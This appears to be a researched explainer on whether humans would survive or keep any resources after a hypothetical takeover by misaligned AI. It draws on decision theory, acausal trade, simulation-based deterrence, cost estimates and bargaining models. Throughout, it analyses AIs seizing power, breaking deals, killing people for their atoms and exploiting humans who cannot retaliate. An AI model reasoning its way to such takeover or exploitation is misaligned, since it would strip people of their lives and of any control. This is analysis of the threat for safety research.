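# Whether humans would keep any share of the future after an AI takeover: bargaining, trade and decision theory

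## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their makers never intended seize effectively all power over human civilisation. In the best-known view of what would happen next, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, expect everyone to die, because people live on, and are made of, resources that the AI could use for something else. Some writers agree that the AI would not care about humans but doubt that everyone would die. Sparing humans would use very little of the AI's resources, and somebody might be able to offer it something in return: aliens, humans in another world where things went better, or whoever is running this world as a simulation, if anyone is. Whether such a deal could work, and how much it could secure for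 humans, depends on bargaining theory and on an old dispute about how a rational agent should choose when somebody else has predicted its choice.

### Takeover, survival and the surviving share

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) as an outcome in which misaligned AIs end up with effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. By misaligned AIs he means ones that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. It doesn't count as takeover if the AIs get this power by paying humans for it in deals that they then largely keep, but it does if they make such deals and break them. The definition also excludes a dictator with an obedient AI, and a future in which emulated human minds hold an appreciable part of the power.

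After a takeover, one can ask whether humans are still alive, whether they live freely on a habitable Earth, and whether they hold any sizeable part of the reachable universe, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or other civilisations stop it. People often confuse these questions and so misunderstand each other. In the comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), several critics pressed him on how few resources it would take to let humans live. He replied that he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity gets nothing. It might get a spare asteroid turned into a computer, a place in an alien zoo, or with luck a star. He had not thought much about which, because it mattered little to him compared with the loss of everything else. One commenter objected that most people care far more about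 whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies, so a forecast that everyone will die should itself be accurate. Soares doubted that people would still say this after reflection.

Even "alive" needs a definition. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if the AI has rewired them into somebody very different without their informed consent, or has scanned and emulated their brain when they would object to that on reflection. He counts an upload (a digital emulation of a particular person's brain) as a survivor if the person agreed to the procedure. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to be dead, by this standard, within 300 years. Soares is stricter in one respect. If rapid industrialisation burns everyone's bodies, he calls that death, even if some of them later enjoy an exotic afterlife. So the two could predict the same events and still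 disagree about whether everyone dies.

It helps to lay out what humans might keep, their surviving share, roughly from cheapest to dearest.

| What humans keep | What that means for them | What the AI gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brain scans | Nobody is conscious; revival depends on a later decision by the AI or a buyer | The effort of scanning, and some storage |
| Uploads | People live as emulations inside a computer | A little computing power and energy |
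| Humans in shelters | Bodies survive while industry wrecks the biosphere outside | Life support, and perhaps some delay |
| An intact Earth | People keep their planet and can go on much as before | A slower start to its industrial expansion |
| A star system | A civilisation has room to grow for a very long time | One star and its planets |
| Half of everything | Humans share the future as equals | Half of what it could have achieved |

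The order of the middle rows comes from Greenblatt. Keeping humans as uploads would take the least from the AI, keeping their bodies alive would take more, and leaving the Earth undamaged would take more still, though he estimates that even this is probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. The star system's place in the table is less certain. Sparing the Earth would reduce the AI's resources mostly by delaying its expansion at the beginning, when it would otherwise be boiling the oceans and dismantling the crust. If the AI kept people as scans and gave them a distant star much later, it would avoid that delay and might lose less than by leaving the Earth alone now.

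The table also shows why a good answer to one question may tell us little about another. A star system would be a splendid outcome for the people living in it but a negligible part of the reachable universe. People also place very different values on the options that take few resources. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes rewarding AIs that show mercy. He would give ten planets for a humanity left in peace on Earth but only two for one that survives purely as uploads.

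### How much the AI minds giving something up

The standard example in these arguments is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky argued that such an AI need not hate anyone, but humans consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

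The paperclip maximiser also has linear returns to resources, meaning that each further unit is worth the same to it however much it already owns. Most humans have diminishing returns for most of what they want. A second house, for example, is worth less to them than the first. Suppose an agent can choose between half the universe for certain and a fair coin toss for all of it or nothing, and that the whole universe is worth 1 to it. An agent with linear returns is indifferent, because both options are worth 0.5. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the certain half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while the coin toss is still worth 0.5. This agent takes the certain half, and would prefer any certain share larger than a quarter to the coin toss.

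Wealth therefore gives a linear agent no reason to be generous. If a paperclip maximiser with a billion galaxies spares a planet, it loses a full planet's worth of paperclips, and this lowers its utility by as much as it would have when the agent was poor. But it will accept any deal with a positive expected gain. If sparing the Earth means giving up one planet for a chance *q* of receiving *g* planets, it accepts whenever *q* × *g* is greater than 1, even if *q* is small.

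Matolcsi expects humans to get much better terms from an AI whose only aim is bounded, such as staying in existence, protecting its reward signal or finishing some large but finite task. The last planet adds almost nothing to such an AI's prospects, while even a modest chance of being switched off seriously threatens them. Nobody knows which kind of AI would take over, if either. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in 2023 that the preferences of most minds are probably messy and not very coherent. The paperclip maximiser is still useful as a hard case because an argument that works on it cannot depend on the AI's kindness.

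Diminishing returns on the human side also matter. Someone who already controls billions of planets may gladly give up a few to save one inhabited Earth elsewhere, but they have less reason to do so if they think the total good in the universe rises linearly with resources.

### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Newcomb's problem is the usual way to introduce the decision theory. A being that is good at predicting people sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player then chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

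An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences. The player's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever was predicted. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and tends to find the opaque box empty because the predictor usually foresees that choice.

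Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories, including functional and updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The being worked out in advance what the player's procedure would return, so fixing that output also fixes the prediction. Let *q* be the being's accuracy. Taking one box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is the better choice when *q* is above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. But if somebody puts the million in the box without regard to what the player will do, an LDT agent takes both boxes, just as a CDT agent would.

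Many philosophers defend CDT, and LDT is unfinished because its supporters have not settled what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure had returned a different answer. No one knows which theory a powerful AI would follow.

The prisoner's dilemma is closer to bargaining. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 paperclips if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets none. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more paperclip than cooperating, so a CDT agent defects. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, both defect and each gets 1. An LDT agent playing against its copy reasons that they will make the same choice because they run the same procedure. The only possible results are then 2 each or 1 each, so it cooperates.

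The LDT agent cooperated with its copy because that got it more paperclips. Soares argued in 2022 against the idea that LDT agents are cooperative by temperament and might go easy on humans too. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and gets 3 paperclips instead of 2.

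Soares concedes an exception. Suppose the agent expects to meet only a few rocks, and all its other opponents cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with rocks. Let *r* be the fraction of rocks. Cooperating with everyone earns 2 on average. Exploiting the rocks earns 3 from each rock but only 1 from everybody else, or 1 + 2*r* on average, which is worse whenever fewer than half the opponents are rocks. So whether an agent should exploit a rock depends on which other agents it expects to meet and how much they have to offer. Soares thinks that the real population of powerful agents, weighted by wealth, does not punish those who exploit rocks. He also thinks that humans who switch on an AI they cannot understand are rocks in the relevant sense, since their decision does not depend on whether that particular AI would repay them. Several of his disagreements with his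 critics are about one of these two claims.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does. Imagine two civilisations too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One values gardens and the other values towers, wherever they are built. Each has 6 units of material. Because of their local geology, the garden lovers need 3 units to build a garden but only 1 to build a tower, while the tower lovers need 1 unit for a garden and 3 for a tower. If each builds what it values, there will be 2 gardens and 2 towers. If each instead builds what the other values, there will be 6 gardens and 6 towers, so both sides will have three times as much of what they value.

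No contract can enforce this trade. The garden lovers would do best by building their own 2 gardens while the tower lovers build them another 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a CDT agent that was sure of its own location would keep its material. The trade works only if each side can predict the other well enough to foresee cheating, and would withhold its own help in response. Each side must also know what the other likes and care about things it will never see, so an AI that valued only the paperclips within its own reach would have nothing to gain.

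Simulations offer a way around some of this. If an AI cannot tell whether it is in the original world or in a simulation whose owner rewards good behaviour, then even CDT gives it a reason to behave well, because doing so might cause the reward. Matolcsi regards simulation offers and acausal trade as basically the same exchange described in two ways, and finds the simulation version easier to think about clearly. Greenblatt mentions that simulations could be used to trade, in effect, with AIs whose decision theory is too naive for acausal trade.

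### How the debate developed

The earliest version of the idea that Matolcsi could find is a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson asked how to influence a rogue AI that one has no power over. He suggested persuading it that it might be living in a simulation run by a powerful friend of humanity, who would reward it for kindness and punish it for harm. He gave the plan a small but not negligible chance of working. In a blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he cited a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga considered a similar case with a human villain and concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational villain should let himself be deterred. Nick Bostrom called the idea anthropic capture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines this as a control method in which an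 AI suspects it is in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would wish.

Soares's 2022 essay argued that neither decision theory nor clever simulations would rescue humanity. In 2023 Christiano replied to a later essay by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that an AI would gain so little from killing humans that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain, and that at such low stakes decision-theoretic reasons for cooperation are quite strong too. Yudkowsky responded to the argument about how little the AI would gain in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published on MIRI's blog in September 2024. He argued that being rich does not make anyone hand over even a trivial sum on request. Matolcsi's essay belongs to the same round of discussion. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds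 It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's thesis as the claim that AI companies will end life on Earth if they succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. Greenblatt published his notes while people were arguing about the book. He had first written them to explain why he expected more deaths than somebody else did, but they ended up serving as a reply to people who expected more deaths than he did.

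### A test for any proposed bargain

Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why an AI might have a small motive to keep humans alive. It might care about them a little, or others might compensate it. Only compensation involves a bargain, but care matters too, because an AI that cares even slightly may keep humans alive without compensation. It would be a mistake to attribute their survival to a trade if the AI would have chosen it anyway.

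A proposed bargain has to meet four conditions. First, someone must have something to offer the AI. After a takeover the humans in that world own nothing the AI could not simply take, so the offer usually has to come from someone elsewhere or someone who acted earlier. Second, the AI must want what is offered. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips, or resources it can turn into paperclips, and does not value human gratitude. Third, the AI must know that it will receive the reward and that the reward depends on what it does. A benefactor who rewards it regardless gives it no reason to cooperate. Fourth, the AI's values must give weight to a reward delivered in the way proposed. Some proposals need it to care about worlds it will never visit, and others need it to take seriously the chance that it is in a simulation.

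Following LDT would not by itself give a paperclip maximiser a reason to leave humanity a few stars, because nobody is offering it anything in return. A civilisation elsewhere could provide a reason by making paperclips if, and only if, the AI spares the humans. The questions are then how many paperclips it would make and whether they are worth more to the AI than the stars.

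## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alive

An AI would spare humans only if its motive for doing so outweighed the cost. Nearly all of that cost comes from lost time, though writers on the subject often quote it in sunlight. Below, *c* is the cost as a fraction of the reachable universe.

### Sunlight, bodies and delay

If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Sunlight that reaches the Earth has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is 150 million kilometres, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*, about 6,400 kilometres. The Earth therefore intercepts π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*², or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the sunlight.

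Human bodies need far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky put the power a human runs on at 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so they need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output. Growing their food would raise this perhaps a hundredfold, since crops store only around 1% of the light that falls on them, but the total would still be much less than the sunlight that reaches Earth.

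These are fractions of one star, and an AI that had taken over could expand to billions of galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimated that the region a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect contains 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight. The Earth's share of sunlight, 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, is 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of this, and the Sun's entire output is 10⁻²⁰.

An AI would lose much more by delaying its expansion into space. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. A signal leaving Earth today could reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year (measured on a grid that stretches with space). Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the proportion lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in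 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. Slower ships can reach less of the universe, but a year's delay reduces what they can reach by about the same proportion at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or a quarter of a galaxy. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already used the yearly figure to argue that humanity need not rush into space, because only the relative loss matters.

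A month's delay would lose the AI more than a billion times as much as giving up the Sun forever. It would lose less by abandoning the Sun than by setting out two milliseconds late. The similar figures for the gap in the collectors (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) and a year's delay (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) can obscure this, because the first is a fraction of one star's light and the second is a fraction of everything within reach. Even if the AI had to run on sunlight for a year before launching, the gap would delay the launch by only about a hundredth of a second.

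Sparing humans would delay an AI, because it would have to expand more slowly on Earth at first or take the time to house people somewhere safe. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. On MIRI's picture of AI progress, which he finds implausible, he put the delay at hours or days. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, guessed that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

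| What the AI gives up | Fraction of the reachable universe | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Ord's power figures |
| All the Sun's output | 10⁻²⁰ | Ord's power figures |
| An hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Ord's yearly loss |
| A day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | Ord's yearly loss |
| Enough to keep humans as uploads | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less | Greenblatt's guess |
| A month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Ord's yearly loss |
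| A year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Ord's yearly loss |
| Enough to keep the Earth undamaged | Probably under 10⁻⁹ | Greenblatt's guess |

Greenblatt gives no separate figure for humans in shelters, but he ranks them between uploads and an undamaged Earth. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain the AI between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ of its resources, equivalent to a delay of two days to five years. A reasonable middle value for *c* is then about 10⁻¹¹, and 10⁻⁹ is a cautious one.

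Ord warns that his limits may not hold if the expansion of space isn't accelerating, in which case the AI would probably lose less by waiting. It could lose more if there are aliens. If the AI would meet other expanding civilisations a billion light years away in every direction, each year of delay moves the meeting point about half a light year inwards, and the AI loses about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of what it would have had.

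### Why an indifferent AI would still kill everyone

None of this helps if the AI places no value on human survival. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* addresses that case. An AI that encloses or dismantles the Sun leaves the Earth to freeze, even if it never attacks humans directly. The Sun is an obvious thing to dismantle because, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

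Soares also points to the energy in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on it for a day. If so, the whole biosphere holds about ten days' worth of the Earth's sunlight, an amount of energy the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond. That energy is useful only at the start, when the AI has few other sources. But the AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun. If burning the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect, an indifferent AI burns it, and the extra speed may let it reach some galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

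His remaining reason is that humans who have just built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them for ever. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that having several superintelligent police officers watch each human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. I see no reason to dispute either reply, but both address only the amount of resources needed, and an AI indifferent to humans would not use even a small amount to keep them alive.

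Christiano thinks the by-products of industry are a much more important danger than the loss of sunlight, and easier to imagine. All the power that factories use on Earth ends up as heat. If they gave off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much to stay in balance. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the absolute temperature would go up by 19%, or around 50 degrees Celsius. Humanity now uses about a ten-thousandth of the power that reaches the Earth as sunlight, so the AI's industry would have to grow a great deal to produce that much heat, but an expanding AI would want to grow fast.

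The argument assumes that the AI wants to expand. An AI content with a few gigawatts would not need the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers in his MIRI essay that AI companies would regard such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also suspects that an AI with a hundred different aims would have at least one that more energy could always advance a little. Greenblatt grants that some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth, but he doubts that this would make much difference, because people could die as a side effect of whatever else those AIs did.

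### What the Arnault comparison refutes

Yudkowsky compared the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, to the same fraction of a billionaire's wealth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, so the equivalent sum is $77. He would not send $77 to a stranger who asked for it. If leaving humans alive would only delay the AI by a month, the equivalent sum is about $3, but he has no more reason to send that.

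Yudkowsky says that people who want AI development to accelerate commonly claim that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will have no use for the Earth and will leave it alone. He aimed the comparison at this claim, and it works against it. Arnault might well spend $77 on a biscuit, but his wanting the biscuit would explain the purchase far better than his fortune would. If he gave money away at random, he would still be unlikely to fund any particular thing, because he would run out after about two billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

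Several readers of the MIRI essay thought Arnault a poor example. He has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. They added that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. Other readers replied that an earlier version of the comparison, which used Bill Gates, had already covered charity. Gates gives money away for his own purposes, which don't include giving it to you. This reply seems right as a defence of the narrow point, because the objections apply to a man who already cares somewhat about other people, and Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that doesn't.

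He goes further when he asks why, if one could make an AI care about humanity, the Solar System would need to be large at all, given that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. For an AI that cared a lot, its size would indeed hardly matter. For one that cared very little, it could matter a great deal. A large universe gives the AI no motive to spare anyone, but it makes a much weaker motive sufficient. The Arnault comparison therefore leaves open whether the AI would have some slight concern for humans, and whether somebody outside might pay it. (Yudkowsky separately denies that comparative advantage would make humans worth trading with.)

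### From caring slightly to spending slightly

Let *m* be everything the AI expects to gain, by its own standards, from sparing humans, as a fraction of the value it puts on the whole reachable universe. If the AI has linear returns to resources, it spares humans when *m* is greater than *c*. Concern for humans, a payment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and the avoidance of a punishment all count towards *m*, and together they can exceed *c* even when none would alone.

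An AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily spend even a little to keep them alive, though people often assume it would. One commenter on the MIRI essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay a dollar for your survival. Your air, food and a safe place to live would have to be manufactured while its industry dismantles the Earth, and they would cost far more than a dollar. The commenter also pointed out that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human in it, all else being equal, and still never act on that preference because it always has another use for the resources.

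A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research proposed an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use for its own purposes. The reader thought that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but with these values and linear returns, it would accept a delay of about twenty minutes at most. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all eight billion people, the value of eight million stars. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³, so a month's delay would lose it at least 17 billion stars, worth 17 trillion units, which is about 2,000 times as much.

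Diminishing returns reverse the result. Suppose one star is still worth 1,000 units, but *N* stars are worth 1,000 × √*N*. For an AI with 10²¹ stars, losing 17 billion of them lowers the total value by 1,000 × 17 billion ÷ (2 × √10²¹), or about 270 units. Killing everyone still lowers it by 8 billion units. The AI therefore accepts the month's delay, and would do so to save as few as 300 people.

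If an AI has logarithmic returns on both human welfare and its own projects, it will spend on humans in exact proportion to how much it cares about them. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight *w* and its own projects a weight 1 − *w*, and spends a share *h* of its resources on humans. It will choose *h* to maximise *w* ln *h* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = *w*. An AI that gave human welfare a billionth of the weight would spend a billionth of the universe on humans, enough to cover a five-year delay.

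An AI may have a mixture of aims. If Yudkowsky is right that such a mixture would probably include an aim that always benefits from more energy, that aim would determine how much the AI values the last few galaxies, even if its other aims were already met. The AI's concern for humans would have to outweigh that aim. How hard this is depends on how much weight the unlimited aim has, which nobody knows.

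### Whether an AI would care even slightly

If an AI cared about humans at all, others would need to offer it less to spare them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives reasons to expect some concern, starting with how little would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend much more than that on goals such as preserving nature, treating fictional characters kindly and respecting gods that most of the people involved don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. In another exchange he added that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more chances there are that at least a trillionth of them favour weaker creatures. He acknowledges that a slight dislike of humans would matter just as much.

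Soares replied in the essay itself that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if that care has to last after the AI becomes extremely capable and reflects on its values. He thinks the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about rather than how much. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but it might satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. Humans who set out to preserve nature might similarly end up redesigning it to remove animal suffering.

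Christiano thought this overstated how specific an AI's concern for humans would have to be. He argued that someone who wants to help a weaker species, and finds that it hates the proposed help, can try something else. They don't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want on reflection to avoid murdering them. In response, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction of its own, though he remained sceptical that it would do right by them.

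When people returned to the dispute in 2024, some pointed out that language models learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of kindness, and that companies then train them to be helpful and harmless. An AI built on a language model might therefore start with roughly as much kindness as people have, even if its makers failed to align it fully. Others answered that kind words from a model are weaker evidence of kind motives than kind behaviour from a person, because the processes that produce them may be different. Human writing also contains a great deal of cruelty, and further training on difficult goals might reduce whatever kindness the model had learned.

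Training on human text makes it more plausible that an AI's values would refer to humans in some way. It is much weaker evidence that they would refer to people now alive or to what those people want. Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes, sees this as a danger as well as a hope, since an AI might become fixated on humans during training and then want to change them against their will. He thinks this is fairly unlikely, because on reflection an AI would probably prefer something less specific. One of his readers expected any human-related values that survived a takeover to produce crude simulated humans who constantly praise the AI's work.

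### When a low price saves nobody

An AI with a motive to keep humans alive might still not do it. The figure *c* applies once the AI is securely in power. While it is still fighting for control, killing people may improve its chances of winning by far more than a billionth, and Greenblatt doubts that a very small motive would restrain it during that fight. Competition between several AIs can also make a month's delay ruinous for any one of them.

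The figure of 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month's delay is right only for a patient AI, one that values a galaxy just as much whether it gets it sooner or later. If the AI instead discounts the future by 10% a year, delaying everything by a month would lose it about 0.8% of the value it expects, hundreds of millions of times what the patient AI would lose. Even at a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, it would lose one part in a million. Greenblatt notes, however, that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from power that it will enjoy only later, and more reason to accept whatever humans can offer it now.

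The AI might also never get round to saving humanity. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when this would take very few resources. Somebody has to notice the opportunity, work out what to do and see it through, and this effort can easily exceed what the goal is worth to them. He considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would fail to save humanity for this reason, since a system that is already reorganising a planet's industry may be better able than a human organisation to handle one more small task.

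## Trade and bargaining power once the AI has won

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still keep them alive if they were useful to it, or if getting rid of them took too much effort. People who hope for this usually appeal to a result from economics or one from the study of war. Both results are sound, but they depend on conditions that would mostly disappear once the AI had won. The first is that a country gains by trading even with a neighbour that is worse at making everything. The second is that two enemies can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

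### Comparative advantage

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky explains David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either 10 hotdogs or 15 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
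| What it makes with trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 45 hotdogs, no buns |
| Hours of work with trade | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 |

Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and each country then has what it wanted. The trade saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five. In the time each country takes to make a bun, Freedonia could make 0.44 of a hotdog and Sylvania 0.67. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between those two figures, and here the rate is half a hotdog per bun.

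The sums are right, but they only compare trading with not trading, and Freedonia could also invade. Suppose an hour of work uses the same amount of energy in both countries, and Freedonia can copy its workers at will, as an AI could. Trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. Seizing the energy Sylvania's workers use would give Freedonia 45 more hours of its own labour, enough to make another 30 hotdogs and 30 buns with 19 hours to spare.

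Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. He makes a similar point about selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault must value the biscuit at more than $77 and also be unable to buy it for less elsewhere. An AI that could use the Earth's sunlight itself would pay humans for their work only if they produced more of what it wanted from that sunlight than it could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they did.

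### Horses and their upkeep

He also points out that the argument from comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. That assumption failed for horses after cars arrived. They could still pull some things, and perhaps had a comparative advantage at some of them, but the work no longer paid for their hay, so owners sent them to the glue factory. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. He expects an AI to take humans apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

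Human workers would also have trouble justifying their upkeep. Because crops waste most of the light that falls on them, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Ordinary solar panels would turn that sunlight into about 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run a couple of today's high-end AI chips. An AI short of energy would therefore keep a worker only if the worker were more useful to it than those chips. The AI would probably have better chips and panels than today's, which would make the comparison even harder for humans to win.

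An AI might not want human labor even for free, because it would have to wait for the workers, check what they did and correct their mistakes, which could take more effort than the work saved. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader imagined a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler may well have a comparative advantage at cooking, since the parent's time is valuable, but somebody has to supervise and the dinner may be inedible.

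### The economists' case for human labour

The economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AIs were better at all of them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops his argument. In one of its examples, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. But she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

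The lawyer hires help because her time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it might run short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers. If it uses its chips to steer a maintenance robot, it has fewer available to search for primes. People don't need chips to stay alive, so the AI could gain by offering them something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after its servers. Making the AI more intelligent would not end this arrangement, because there are infinitely many primes and it could always use more computing power to find more of them.

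The argument holds only if the AI is short of something that human workers use little of, and if the AI always has a valuable use for a bit more of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the AI is short of energy, it will do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

This is a good answer to the claim that human labour must become worthless once AIs are better at everything. While chips are scarce, wages could even be high. But chips are scarce because few factories make them, and an expanding AI would build more. Sooner or later it would run short of energy or matter instead, and keeping people alive uses both. The argument also holds only if the AI has to pay. After a takeover it could force people to maintain its servers in return for food, and it would need only as many people as the servers required. It might keep some technicians for some years, but that gives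 it no reason to keep eight billion people, many of them too young or too old to work, or to leave them the Earth.

### How two sides would split the gains

Suppose nevertheless that humans could save the AI some trouble by cooperating. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from such an agreement. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each would get if they failed to agree. Call this *a* for the AI and *b* for the humans. Of all the agreements open to them, Nash's rule selects the one that maximises

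(AI's payoff − *a*) × (humans' payoff − *b*).

If the AI and the humans are dividing a total of 1 and both have linear returns, each side gets its disagreement payoff (*a* for the AI, *b* for the humans) plus half of whatever is left over. The humans' share is then *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

After a takeover the AI can take everything. Let *t* be the fraction of the total it would lose by doing so. Without an agreement the AI gets 1 − *t* and humans get nothing. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains from an agreement, so it gives humans *t* ÷ 2, half of the loss the AI avoids if they give in. Their share falls towards zero as *t* does. Humans get even less if they have diminishing returns, because they then need an agreement more badly. If they value a share *h* at √*h*, the product is √*h* × (*t* − *h*), which is largest when *h* = *t* ÷ 3.

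Because the total is so large, even a very small *t* would be worth a great deal in theory. Suppose people could delay the AI's expansion by one hour before it overcame them. The AI would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the reachable universe, and the linear version of Nash's rule would give humans half of that, 10⁻¹⁴. On Ord's lowest count of the stars within reach, that is ten million stars. But Nash assumed that the two sides could make a binding agreement. The stars would be due long after the hour had passed, when people could no longer delay the AI, so it would have no reason to hand them over.

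### Bargaining instead of fighting

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war, since fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy 20% of it. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original total, from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40%. More generally, the range of acceptable splits is as wide as the fraction that war would destroy.

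The same reasoning gives an upper limit on what an AI would concede to humans. Let *q* be the probability that humans would win a fight, and *k* the fraction of the reachable universe that the AI would lose through the fighting itself. If the AI fights, it expects to end up with about 1 − *q* − *k* of the reachable universe. It will therefore accept any settlement in which it gives up less than *q* + *k*.

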